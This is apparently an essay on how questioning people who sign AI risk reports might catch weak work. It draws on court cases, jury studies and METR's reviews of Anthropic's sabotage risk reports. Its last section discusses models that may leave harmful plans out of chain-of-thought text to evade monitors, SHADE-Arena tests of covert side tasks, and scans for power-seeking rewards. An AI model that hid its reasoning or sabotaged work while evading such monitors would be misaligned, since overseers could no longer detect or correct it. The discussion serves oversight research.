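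Kennedy dissented again, now with figures from New Mexico. Between 2008 and 2010, subpoenas for analysts in impaired-driving cases had risen by 71 percent to 1,600, in a state with ten analysts. Ginsburg replied that analysts who are subpoenaed do not always appear in court, and that some prosecutors summoned every analyst with any connection to a sample. In Michigan, analysts had testified on 0.7 percent of tests in 2006 and 1 percent in 2010. The Michigan figures suggest that a right to question people can be workable if those who hold it seldom use it, but they omit the days that analysts spend travelling or waiting outside a courtroom.

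### An "independent" opinion from someone else's notes

Razatos had offered no opinion of his own about Bullcoming's blood, so prosecutors could still try calling a substitute who would give one. Arizona tried this against Jason Smith, whom police had found with a large quantity of suspected drugs in December 2019. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state's crime laboratory, tested eight items, typed notes on her methods and results, and signed a report. She then left the laboratory for unexplained reasons. Three weeks before the trial, prosecutors replaced her as a witness with Greggory Longoni, who had no connection to the case. They told the court that he would give an "independent opinion" and that they expected it to match hers.

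Longoni prepared by reading Rast's report and notes. At trial he discussed four of the items. For Item 26, he testified that the laboratory's policies had been followed and that the methods were a microscopic examination and a chemical colour test. The prosecutor asked whether there had been a "blank", a test run with no sample, which shows whether the equipment is clean. Longoni answered, "According to the notes, yes." He then gave his independent opinion that the item was a usable quantity of marijuana. The jury convicted Smith.

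Arizona's appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that Rast's notes only showed how Longoni had formed his opinion and were not used as proof of what she had done. On this view, Longoni was the only witness Smith had a right to question, and Smith's lawyer had been free to do so.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that outcome, and seven of them agreed on the main reason. Longoni could identify the drugs only by assuming that Rast had run certain tests, followed certain protocols and obtained certain results. If she had lied about all of this, his opinion would have been worthless, so the jury could believe him only if it also believed her. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Longoni had become Rast's "mouthpiece". She concluded that the prosecution was using Rast's statements as true, whatever it called them, and that Smith could not question Rast.

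A chief executive who reads an evaluation team's report and declares the risk very low is in a similar position. The executive may have thought hard about the evidence and even corrected a bad inference, which is more than Longoni did. But calling the judgement independent gives no more reason to think the team ran the tests properly. A questioner could ask the executive why the results justify the rating, but would have to ask the team how it got the results.

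Kagan wrote that Longoni, as a substitute, could still have described how the laboratory normally worked or explained the techniques in general terms. He could also have answered a hypothetical question about what would follow if certain results were true, provided the prosecution proved those results in some other way. An AI safety attester could sign a similarly conditional statement, such as "If the evaluation team's account of its tests is correct, the risk is low." A reader would then know that the attester was vouching for the inference and that somebody else had to vouch for the tests.

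Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that Longoni had gone too far by asserting as fact that Rast had followed the laboratory's procedures. But he called the majority's broader rule a "crippling wound on modern evidence law". He recalled that courts once required experts to answer hypothetical questions, which lawyers abused so badly that one question filled 83 typed pages. Alito trusted jurors to obey an instruction to use the notes only to judge the quality of the expert's opinion. Kagan's answer is more convincing, because jurors can't judge an opinion based on a test without asking whether the test happened as described. Alito's history is still a useful warning for anyone drafting a conditional sign-off, because readers learn very little from an approval that depends on fifty assumptions.

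### What courts have done since

The Supreme Court did not decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial, leaving that to the Arizona court. Kagan observed that laboratories also keep records for accreditation or quality control, and that some notes are just reminders. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Smith v. Arizona*, argues that Rast's notes clearly were testimonial, since she would not have made them without the coming trial. According to NC Criminal Law's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* (2026), most disputes over the rule are still about a statement's purpose and whether the prosecution is relying on it being true.

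Trial judges also want to know whether a supervisor who reviewed a test may testify in place of the person who ran it. Denning explains in *Smith v. Arizona and So Many Unanswered Questions* that one can read *Smith* as an almost complete ban on substitutes, or as a ban only on witnesses remote from the case. She describes a Minnesota appeal in which the court accepted a technical reviewer who had independently examined the machine-generated DNA profiles. But in *State v. Hall-Haught* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court reversed a conviction because a laboratory supervisor had presented a blood test that an absent analyst had performed. Ankney (2025) reports in *Maine Supreme Judicial Court Vacates Conviction Based on Confrontation Clause* that Maine's highest court likewise vacated a conviction for drug trafficking that caused a death, because a toxicologist had testified about other people's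 tests.

The question is hardest when many people share the work, the problem Sharp discusses in *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams* (2026). In *State v. Gabaldon* (2026), a New Mexico Court of Appeals case, the prosecution described DNA analysis as a six-step "assembly line," with an analyst reviewing the raw data at the end. The defendant argued that the technicians' output was itself evidence against him.

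The Minnesota reviewer had examined the data behind the conclusion, much as NSPE's ethics board expects of engineers who seal other people's plans. An AI attester who had read a good sample of the test transcripts would have similar grounds to say they were vouching for more than a colleague's word.

### What the expert may say

The Confrontation Clause determines whom a defendant may question. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which also apply in civil cases, govern what an expert may say in a federal court, and many states have similar rules.

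Under Rule 702, a qualified expert may give an opinion if it will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 requires the side calling the expert to show the judge that each condition is more likely than not to be met. It also requires the opinion itself to reflect a reliable application of the methods, whereas the old text required the expert to have applied them reliably. The rule-makers explained that many courts had wrongly let juries hear opinions with a weak basis and decide how much weight to give them.

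An AI evaluation could meet most of these conditions and fail the last one. Suppose testers use a sound method to show that a model failed 50 virology tasks. An attester could justifiably conclude that the model failed those tasks, but not that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon. In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when only the expert's say-so connects it to the data.

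Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible facts if experts in their field would reasonably do so. A doctor can rely on a nurse's notes, for example. The expert's own side may normally reveal such facts to the jury only if their value in helping the jury judge the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. In criminal cases, *Smith v. Arizona* now limits such disclosure further. Rule 705 lets an expert state an opinion and the reasons for it without first giving the underlying data, but the other side can demand the data in cross-examination.

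Rule 705 lets an expert state a conclusion first and give the data later, which is roughly the order an executive summary of a risk report follows. This works in court because an opponent has the right to ask for the data and will do so if the conclusion looks weak. Readers of a published risk report have no such right. Federal rule-makers have proposed a separate Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence offered without an expert.

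### English and Australian alternatives

English civil courts try to settle much of this before the trial. An expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to the side paying the expert. The expert must sign a statement that separates the facts they know first-hand from the rest. The report must also identify who carried out each test it relies on, give that person's qualifications, and state whether the expert supervised the test. Longoni could not have written such a report without revealing that Rast had done all the work. The duty to the court also applies in English criminal trials, but Gareth Jenkins told the Horizon inquiry that he had not understood what it required of him.

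After receiving the report, the other side may send the expert written questions. It can normally do so only once, within 28 days, and only to clarify the report. The answers become part of the report. If the expert does not answer, the court can stop the side that hired the expert from relying on the evidence. Written questions are cheap and leave a record, but lawyers can help polish the answers, and with only one round, the other side cannot follow up on an evasive answer.

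The court can also order opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, where they disagree and why. If they agree on every measurement and differ over a single assumption, the trial can concentrate on that assumption.

A joint statement is of little use if its signers won't defend it. In Jones v Kaney, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case, a man injured in a road accident sued the psychologist he had hired as an expert. According to his claim, she had signed a joint statement, drafted by the other side's expert, that badly damaged his case. When his solicitors questioned her, she said that the statement did not reflect what she had agreed on the telephone and that she had felt under some pressure to sign. He settled for much less than he had hoped. The court ruled that clients could sue their own experts for negligence, which gives experts a stronger reason to read what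 they sign.

Australian courts developed concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing", in which experts testify together, and English courts have since adopted it. The experts usually write a joint report first. In court, the judge takes them through their disagreements one at a time. Each expert explains a position, comments on what the others have said and may question them directly, before the lawyers ask their own questions. It is harder for an expert to bluff when another expert in the field can respond at once.

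The method is less likely to expose an assumption that all the experts share. A panel drawn from the Nimrod project, for instance, might only have confirmed its members' belief that the aircraft was safe anyway. A confident speaker may also dominate a cautious one, so the judge has to notice and bring the cautious expert back into the discussion.

### What a company could borrow

A company could adopt several of these practices without a courtroom. Its risk report could name the person who ran each test and state whether the attester supervised it. The company could treat the attester's written answers as part of the report, so that later readers could hold the company to them. An outside reviewer and the company's own specialist could write a joint statement showing whether they disagreed about the data or what it meant. The specialists and the attester could also take questions together,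 so that the attester could explain the overall judgement and the people who ran the tests could correct any factual mistakes.

Notice-and-demand laws suggest a way to limit the burden. The company could announce what a sign-off relies on, and a reviewer could demand to question only the testers responsible for the doubtful parts. If a tester had left, a colleague could run the test again, as Ginsburg suggested for Bullcoming's blood sample. Retesting is often easier with an AI model than with forensic evidence, because a company that has kept the model and the test can repeat the test without using up a sample.

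A company has no reason to copy the Confrontation Clause so strictly that it excludes a reliable report because the author is absent. The clause protects defendants who may go to prison, and it applies even when there is a better way to check a report than questioning its author. A safety reviewer who can't reach the author should give the report less weight and look for other evidence, such as the raw results. But the reviewer should not count missing evidence of danger in the model's favour. A company that discarded a test suggesting a dangerous ability because its author had left would be giving the model a protection meant for defendants.

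Other features of a trial are harder to reproduce inside a company. Defence lawyers have a client who wants them to find flaws in the expert's report, and they can often obtain the laboratory's records. A colleague who reviews a risk report may want the model released as much as the report's author does. Witnesses testify under oath and can be prosecuted for lying, while an employee who answers evasively may face no penalty.

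A judge can order an expert to answer and exclude the expert's opinion if the answer isn't good enough. The closest equivalent in a company is the power to hold up a release until the attester has answered properly. Under Anthropic's ordinary procedure, the same two people decide whether a risk report is adequate and would have to defend it under questioning.

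## Does questioning catch weak work, and what does it cost?

Courts use cross-examination to expose weak evidence, and psychologists have tested how well it works in staged trials since the 1990s. They found that questioning often fails to alert jurors to flaws in scientific method, though it does better with flaws that anyone can grasp. Questioning might also improve a sign-off because a signer who expects hard questions may check the work more carefully beforehand, which would help even if nobody in the audience could have spotted a mistake. The trial experiments don't test this effect, since they measure only what the audience learns. The best evidence on it comes from research on explanation and accountability.

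### Reading a report without asking anything

Documentary review is cheaper than questioning, but it has its own problems. In *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, de Roo, Stevens and de Poot (2025) gave 133 judges, defence lawyers and prosecutors in the Netherlands two forensic reports each, one sound and one unsound, written with help from two forensic experts. The unsound reports made three claims that the evidence did not support and twice committed the prosecutor's fallacy, confusing the chance of finding such evidence if the defendant is innocent with the chance that the defendant is innocent.

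Half of the participants rated the sound report as reliable, and 44 percent rated the unsound one as reliable. Twenty-two percent called the sound report unreliable, and only 32 percent called the unsound one unreliable. The average ratings were 3.3 and 3.1 on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants mentioned the prosecutor's fallacy seven times in all their written comments.

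Among the 97 participants who remembered which institution had produced their reports, the unsound reports scored higher with the logo of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a well-known laboratory, than with the logo of an invented one. People with longer careers in criminal law also rated both kinds of report as more reliable. A famous AI company's name could easily lead readers to overrate an unsound risk report, though nobody seems to have tested this.

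### What jurors learn from cross-examination

In a mock-jury experiment, volunteers read or watch a trial, and researchers change one feature of it at a time. Cross-examination has worked if it lowers jurors' trust in a flawed test but not in a sound one. If it lowers their trust in both, it has only made them suspicious.

In 2019, Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera, psychologists at the City University of New York, ran one of the most direct tests, described in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*. They showed 192 mock jurors a filmed lawsuit by a young man whose school had put him in remedial classes because of a low IQ score. In the sound version, a psychologist used a test that gave highly consistent scores and did not know what score to expect. In another version, she had tested only children whom school officials already thought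 might need remedial classes, so her expectations could have affected the results. In a third, the test gave less consistent scores.

Some jurors heard a cross-examination in which the psychologist explained these problems and, where it applied, admitted that her expectations could have made the test invalid. This did not help them tell the flawed tests from the sound one. A cross-examination can hardly do better than get the witness to concede the point, so the difficulty lay with the jurors.

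Chorn and Kovera also gave a written summary of the evidence to 111 judges and 95 lawyers. The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed tests as the sound one. The lawyers noticed the less reliable test and rated it lower, but they did not do the same for the test affected by the psychologist's expectations.

The lawyers also wrote questions they would ask the psychologist. Austin (2013) describes these questions in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, an earlier dissertation on what appear to be the same lawyers. Of the 29 lawyers who read about the psychologist with prior expectations and wrote questions, 10 (34 percent) asked about those expectations. Some lawyers misunderstood the reliability scores, on which 1 means perfect consistency, and took a score of about 0.7 to mean that the test was wrong 30 percent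 of the time. Only 18 percent of the lawyers had any scientific training.

Questioning fails if the questioner misses a flaw in the work, and it can also fail if the audience does not see why the flaw matters. A company risks the first failure if it chooses a clever generalist to question its attester, and the second if it leaves the decision to executives who cannot follow the exchange.

Kovera reviewed three decades of such work in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Cross-examination helped jurors notice that a study had no control group, the untreated group that shows what would have happened anyway. It did not help them notice poor construct validity, meaning that a test does not measure what it is supposed to. Austin notes that even in the study on missing control groups, the jurors' better understanding did not change their verdicts.

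Many disputes over AI evaluations are about construct validity. A specialist might object that a set of virology questions tests textbook knowledge, whereas a would-be attacker mostly needs help fixing failed experiments. Going by the jury studies, a lay audience could hear this exchange and trust the test as much as before.

### When the questioner has a record of errors

Studies of forensic evidence give a more mixed picture. *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (2020), from CSAFE, an American research centre on forensic statistics, reports an experiment in which 1,260 people read about a criminal case. A firearms examiner testified that the defendant's gun matched the evidence, that it could not be excluded, or that the result was inconclusive. Some participants also read a cross-examination of the examiner, but this did not consistently lead them to discount the examiner's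 conclusions.

Cross-examination had more effect when the lawyer could ask about the examiner's own mistakes. Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, gave 1,420 people a trial transcript in which an examiner had compared bite marks or fingerprints. Some examiners had taken blind proficiency tests, in which a laboratory slips in samples whose answers it knows. Of those tested, the weaker examiners had made six mistakes in the past year and the stronger ones none. Cross-examination significantly reduced guilty votes when the examiner had a poor record, and examiners with a perfect record withstood it better than other examiners.

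Questioning did the most damage to the examiners who deserved less trust, which is close to what a reviewer of sign-offs would want. But the effect was limited. CSAFE's *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (2020) reports that the error-prone examiners still won convictions 65 percent of the time in one experiment and 71 percent in the other. The jurors also did not lower their opinion of bite-mark or fingerprint comparison as methods.

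In another bite-mark study, *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations* (2019), jurors found a forensic dentist less credible, and were less likely to convict, when he admitted relying on subjective judgement. They reacted the same way when he admitted having seen unnecessary case information that could have biased him. He could have avoided the second problem by arranging not to see it until he had examined the marks. An AI evaluator could also score transcripts without knowing which result would allow a release.

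Jurors can understand six errors in a year without statistics, and an examiner cannot easily explain them away. The lawyers in the 2019 Horizon trial had a similar advantage because they held Fujitsu's logs of known errors. Few AI attesters have such a record of errors. A company could create one by asking its evaluators to assess models with planted faults and counting how many they miss.

### The damage to sound work

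Hostile questions can also harm a witness who has done nothing wrong. In a 1990 experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues, which Austin describes, a lawyer began cross-examining a psychological expert with a question that attacked the expert's credibility. In some versions the expert agreed with the suggestion, in others the expert denied it, and in others the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. Participants thought less of the expert in every version. A reviewer who wanted to stop a release or a colleague with a grudge could exploit this.

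Bringing in a rival expert often has the same effect. Kovera reports that jurors who heard two experts disagree tended to doubt both, whichever was right. They did better when the second expert used a visual demonstration to show them the flaws and how these undermined the conclusion. AI reviewers could do something similar by showing decision-makers a few complete test transcripts instead of arguing about an average score.

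Lawyers may also question research regardless of its merit. In one of Kovera's studies, 95 percent of lawyers said they would try to exclude the other side's expert, and the quality of the research made no difference. They questioned the validity of the good study as often as that of the bad ones. This is reasonable for a lawyer with a client to defend, but it means a challenge alone is not evidence that the research is weak.

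These experiments are an imperfect guide to questioning at AI companies. The mock jurors were laypeople, and most could not ask questions when an answer confused them. An attester's questioners could be specialists who already know what construct validity is, and they could keep asking until they understood. The jury studies give good reason to doubt that a public hearing would teach the public much about subtle faults, but they are much weaker evidence about a small panel of evaluators with access to the raw results.

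### What explaining does to the person who explains

People often believe they understand how something works until they try to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account.

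Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. Later researchers found that children and experts also overestimate their understanding.

One explanation for the illusion is that people confuse knowing what a device is for with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a wireless speaker "works" and wants instructions for connecting a phone, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, an executive could feel well informed about a bioweapon classifier because they know it blocks dangerous requests, but that knowledge wouldn't help them judge what kinds of request would get past it.

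People may also mistake being able to get an answer for knowing it. Attesters with an excellent evaluation team are especially likely to do this, because the team can answer any question they ask. Asking them to write one page, without help, on how the main test works would quickly show them how much they understand on their own, and nobody else would need to be present.

Newer experiments complicate this. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the other five. People might simply give lower ratings the second time they are asked, so two further experiments added a comparison group that explained nothing. Explaining one thing still lowered people's reported knowledge of others.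 Trying to explain a zip, for instance, made people less sure that they knew how snow forms.

If the effect is this general, an attester who struggles to explain one test may become less confident in the whole report, which is probably useful. But that loss of confidence would be a poor guide to where the report is weak, since it would extend to parts the attester understands well, so someone would still have to compare the explanation with the evidence.

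A lower rating also doesn't mean better understanding. The participants had no decisions to make and faced no penalty for being wrong. The experiments support asking attesters to explain a report before they sign, when they can still learn what they don't know. The experiments don't show how many attesters would make the effort to learn it.

### When expecting questions improves a decision

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to others. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments on how this expectation affects judgement and concluded that it can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the rules under which people have to justify themselves.

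People were most likely to think hard and criticise their own reasoning when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to an audience whose views they didn't know. The best audience was also well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about how people reached a decision than about what they decided.

Each of these conditions has a fairly simple explanation. People who already know the audience's view can save effort by agreeing with it. Those who have already committed to a view tend to look for arguments in its favour, which Lerner and Tetlock call defensive bolstering. People are tempted to defend their result when the audience cares only about that.

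Tetlock had shown the importance of timing in a 1983 experiment in which people read evidence about a murder case. Normally, the evidence they read first had too much influence on their verdict. This bias disappeared when they were told before reading that they would have to justify their judgement, but not when they were told only afterwards.

Accountability can also make people worse at ignoring irrelevant details. In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from a useful fact, such as hours of study, mixed with irrelevant ones. People who expected to justify their predictions were influenced more by the irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they had. An attester who prepared for questions the same way might write a longer but less accurate risk report.

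Tetlock told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that being accountable almost always influences how people decide, "but it's not always good". A review by Hall (2015) lists some of the harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources and flawed appraisals of staff.

Most of this research used students in laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* tested professional staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could push them towards information that the people they answered to would find acceptable. A safety manager who answers to a chief executive with a launch date in mind has a similar incentive.

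By Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, a review that starts after the approval comes too late to do the most good. The approvers have already taken a position, so questions may only make them better at defending it. The conditions would be better met if approvers knew before the tests began that they would be questioned by a competent outsider who had not taken a public position on the release.

The prospect of questioning can make signers prepare even if it never catches anyone. If a company questioned one sign-off in five and chose it only after all five were complete, every signer would have a reason to prepare, although the questioning could expose faults only in the one chosen. Signers would prepare seriously only if the questioner could recognise a bad answer and a bad answer had consequences. Just naming the responsible person is a weaker measure, and the American rule that required this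 for audits had little measurable effect on their quality.

### The Sizewell B inquiry

Some governments have examined technical claims in hearings far more thorough than any an AI company is likely to face. One of the longest in Britain concerned Sizewell B, a nuclear power station that the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build on the Suffolk coast. It would be the country's first pressurised water reactor, a type already common abroad.

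The public inquiry opened in January 1983 and closed in March 1985, after 340 days of hearings. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, presided with the help of technical assessors. The Board's witnesses explained their case on safety, cost and the need for electricity, and objectors could cross-examine them. The evidence came to about 16 million words. Layfield delivered his report in December 1986, and the government approved the station in March 1987, more than four years after the inquiry opened.

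The inquiry cost many millions of pounds, most of which the Board spent. The government refused to fund the objectors, so they had to raise money for their own lawyers and experts, and for long stretches they could not afford to have anyone in the room. The Board, which had the most reason to hide any weaknesses in its case, could therefore afford the most preparation, while its questioners had to choose a few topics.

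Layfield recommended approval, subject to the nuclear inspectors being satisfied about safety. The lengthy questioning also exposed a gap in nuclear regulation. The authorities had never explained to the public how much risk from a nuclear station they considered tolerable, or why. Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, publish guidelines, which it did in 1988. British regulators still use their approach, including a limit for the public of about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year from any large industrial plant.

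This result was valuable, and a review of the Board's documents alone might not have found it, because the missing assumption belonged to the regulator. Similarly, AI companies have not settled how low a risk must be before an approver may call it "very low".

The inquiry did less well on costs. Layfield concluded that Sizewell B would probably be the cheapest way to provide new generating capacity. But when the government tried to sell the electricity industry in 1989, investors would not accept the costs of nuclear power. The government withdrew the nuclear stations from the sale and shelved plans for more reactors of the same type. Some of the difference arose because private investors wanted a higher return than the state had assumed, and better questions would not have caught that. But investors with their own money at stake also examined the costs more sceptically than the inquiry had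 in 340 days.

### Ten years of peanut butter

American agencies once had to hold trial-like hearings, with sworn witnesses and cross-examination, before making certain rules. The best-known example is the Food and Drug Administration's rule on what manufacturers may call peanut butter. The agency first proposed a standard in 1959. By the time it held a hearing in the mid-1960s, the main dispute was whether peanut butter should contain at least 90 percent peanuts, as the agency wanted, or 87 percent, as manufacturers preferred.

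The hearing, a dispute over three percentage points, produced a transcript of 7,736 pages. The agency kept the figure of 90 percent in its final order in 1968. The manufacturers challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 1970, eleven years after the first proposal.

It was an extreme case, but the agency's formal hearings were usually slow. In a 1972 study of the agency's procedures, law professor Robert Hamilton examined 16 formal hearings from the previous decade. Every proceeding had taken at least two years from proposal to final order, and the average was about four. He found the hearings drawn out and repetitive. In 1990 Congress removed most food standards from this procedure, but not those for dairy products and maple syrup.

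Part of the trouble was that cross-examination did not suit the question. A lawyer can usefully ask a chemist how they measured the peanuts in a jar, but no witness could prove that 90 percent was the right minimum, because that depended on what shoppers expect and how much freedom manufacturers should have. Each side could keep calling witnesses as long as it could pay them, and the manufacturers gained from every month of delay.

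A hearing on an AI sign-off could go wrong in the same way. An attester could answer questions for weeks about whether a model's benefits justify a small chance of catastrophe without anyone learning more, because that is a value judgment rather than a question of fact, such as whether the testers let the model use its tools. Unlike in the peanut butter case, delay would hurt the company, so it would have a reason to cut the questioning short, while an opponent of the release would have a reason to prolong it.

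### The science court that never sat

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, thought officials could get better technical advice by separating facts from policy. In 1967 he proposed an institution for scientific judgement, which became known as the science court. A presidential advisory task force worked out the details in 1976.

Each side in a dispute would choose an advocate with scientific training. The advocates would exchange lists of factual claims, and each would accept or challenge the other's claims. A mediator would try to narrow the remaining disagreements. The advocates would then cross-examine each other on the claims still in dispute, before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who understood the methods but had no stake in the outcome. The panel would publish its view of the facts, including what nobody knew, but would not recommend what to do.

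The task force wanted to test this, but no federal science court ever heard a case. Minnesota came fairly close in 1977, when farmers were protesting against a high-voltage power line across their land. Governor Rudy Perpich suggested a science court on whether the line endangered their health. The protesters also wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line, and the parties never agreed on terms. In the 1980s Kantrowitz and his colleagues at Dartmouth College ran a few small exercises on missile defence, which were instructive, but no decision depended on them.

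So there is no record of what a science court would cost or how often it would be right. Its critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values cleanly, since choosing which facts to examine already favours one side. The farmers in Minnesota understood that if the only question was whether the power line was harmful, they would lose as soon as the panel found no proof of harm. The engineers at Morton Thiokol lost in the same way when NASA asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe.

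Exchanging written claims still looks like a good idea, and it takes little effort. Anthropic's August risk report already sets out its argument on misalignment as numbered claims. A reviewer could mark each one as accepted, disputed or impossible to judge, and question the attester only about the last two groups. If the reviewer accepted six of the eight main claims, this would save most of the time that full hearings spend on points nobody contests.

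### An illustrative calculation

No one has measured how often AI safety reports are flawed or how many flaws questioning would stop, so the numbers here are invented to show which quantities matter. Suppose companies write 1,000 reports and 10 percent are flawed. Signers approve 95 percent of the 900 sound reports (855) and 90 percent of the 100 flawed ones (90). Of the 945 signed reports, 9.5 percent are flawed. That is barely below the 10 percent rate for all reports, so a signature gives readers little added evidence that a report is sound.

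Now suppose that questioning every signer stops half of the flawed reports and a tenth of the sound ones. Then 45 flawed reports and about 770 sound ones pass, so 5.5 percent of the reports that pass are flawed. If questioning stops only a fifth of the flawed reports, 72 of them pass and the flawed share is 8.6 percent.

The table adds two other cases. In one, reviewers ask no questions and stop reports at the rates at which the Dutch judges and lawyers called them unreliable. In the other, nobody stops a report, but staff correct a fifth of the flawed reports before signature because they expect questions.

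| Case | Flawed reports that pass | Sound reports that pass | Share flawed | Sound reports stopped for each flawed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature alone | 90 | 855 | 9.5% | – |
| Questioning stops half of the flawed, a tenth of the sound | 45 | 770 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Questioning stops a fifth of the flawed, a tenth of the sound | 72 | 770 | 8.6% | 4.8 |
| Reading only, at the rates found by de Roo and colleagues | 62 | 669 | 8.4% | 6.6 |
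| Better preparation corrects a fifth of the flawed | 72 | 874 | 7.6% | None |

As the last column roughly shows, a company with good questioning holds up about two sound reports for each flawed one it stops, and questions 21 signers to find that flawed one. With poor questioning, it holds up almost five and has to question more than 50. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to a report that is stopped. If a sound report comes back a week later with a clearer explanation, the loss is small even at five to one. But if each stop meant a hearing like the one on peanut butter, no company would accept two to one unless the flawed report could have led to a disaster.

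Better preparation that corrects a fifth of the flawed reports before signature leaves a smaller share flawed than questioning that catches a fifth of them afterwards, and it delays nobody. But this assumes that staff who expect questions will fix their mistakes. If they instead give their audience what it finds acceptable, as the advertising professionals did, just as many reports will be flawed and the flaws will be harder to find.

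## What has questioning added to reviews of AI companies' safety claims?

There is a small record of outsiders questioning AI companies about their safety claims, mostly from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator. Between August 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed five of Anthropic's risk assessments and described what it had asked, which objections it dropped after hearing the answers, and how much control Anthropic had over the published text. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating every time, but by asking questions it found mistakes that a reader of the reports alone could not have found.

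### An answer that changed when METR asked again

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report relied partly on its models' chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. A monitor may catch a harmful plan there. This works less well if training has rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, because the model may have learned to leave harmful plans out of the text. To judge the argument, a reviewer needed to know how much Anthropic's training had rewarded such reasoning.

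For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the evaluator an unredacted draft of the report, a draft of an internal review and some sample test data. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions it wanted to rely on, and asked the company to confirm each one or say that it couldn't, with a short explanation. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that this might be wrong, and revised parts of the report.

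Nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It gave an answer it apparently believed, and checked properly only when METR wanted more detail. The architect on the Hyatt Regency project also received a reassuring answer about the walkways, but he did not ask to see the calculation.

METR followed up on four other subjects, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had reported a problem with the risk report. Anthropic staff answered some questions in writing and others in calls. METR could not directly verify some answers, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model, and had to take them on trust.

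METR asked to check the written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. If the company had misstated something, those employees might unknowingly contradict it. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. This is weak evidence, partly because volunteers are not a random sample. Even with random selection, if one in five of the relevant staff knew of a problem, one interview would miss it 80 percent of the time, and five would miss it about 33 percent of the time.

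An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. The total fell because Anthropic had revised its report and answered other points directly. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. METR understood informally that this was to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

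### Two dozen questions about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote a similar report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and shared it with METR on 11 February 2026. METR again saw the passages hidden from the public, five in all, and a draft of the internal review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* says that METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, some of which took several rounds of messages.

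One question concerned Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan them for any that rewarded seeking power. METR considered the published account of this scan a significant weakness. Anthropic replied with results from the scan, further scans and a human review, and METR downgraded the issue to minor. The correspondence also revealed that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks. Anthropic had done a basic human check that these tasks did not look worse than the rest.

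Opus 4.6 had scored worryingly well on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another answer, Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but thought other experiments in the report were slightly more likely to have undetected faults. Someone who had read only the report would have had no reason to change their view on either point.

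METR also dropped two minor objections after receiving private answers. One was about why the new model refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic's explanation satisfied METR, but the public still doesn't know what it was. Private questioning can settle a reviewer's doubt without letting anyone else judge whether the reviewer was right.

Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. One of the significant issues was a flaw in Anthropic's reasoning, which METR could have found without asking any questions. Anthropic had argued mainly that reinforcement learning was unlikely to give the model dangerous goals, and METR pointed out that such goals could also come from earlier stages of training.

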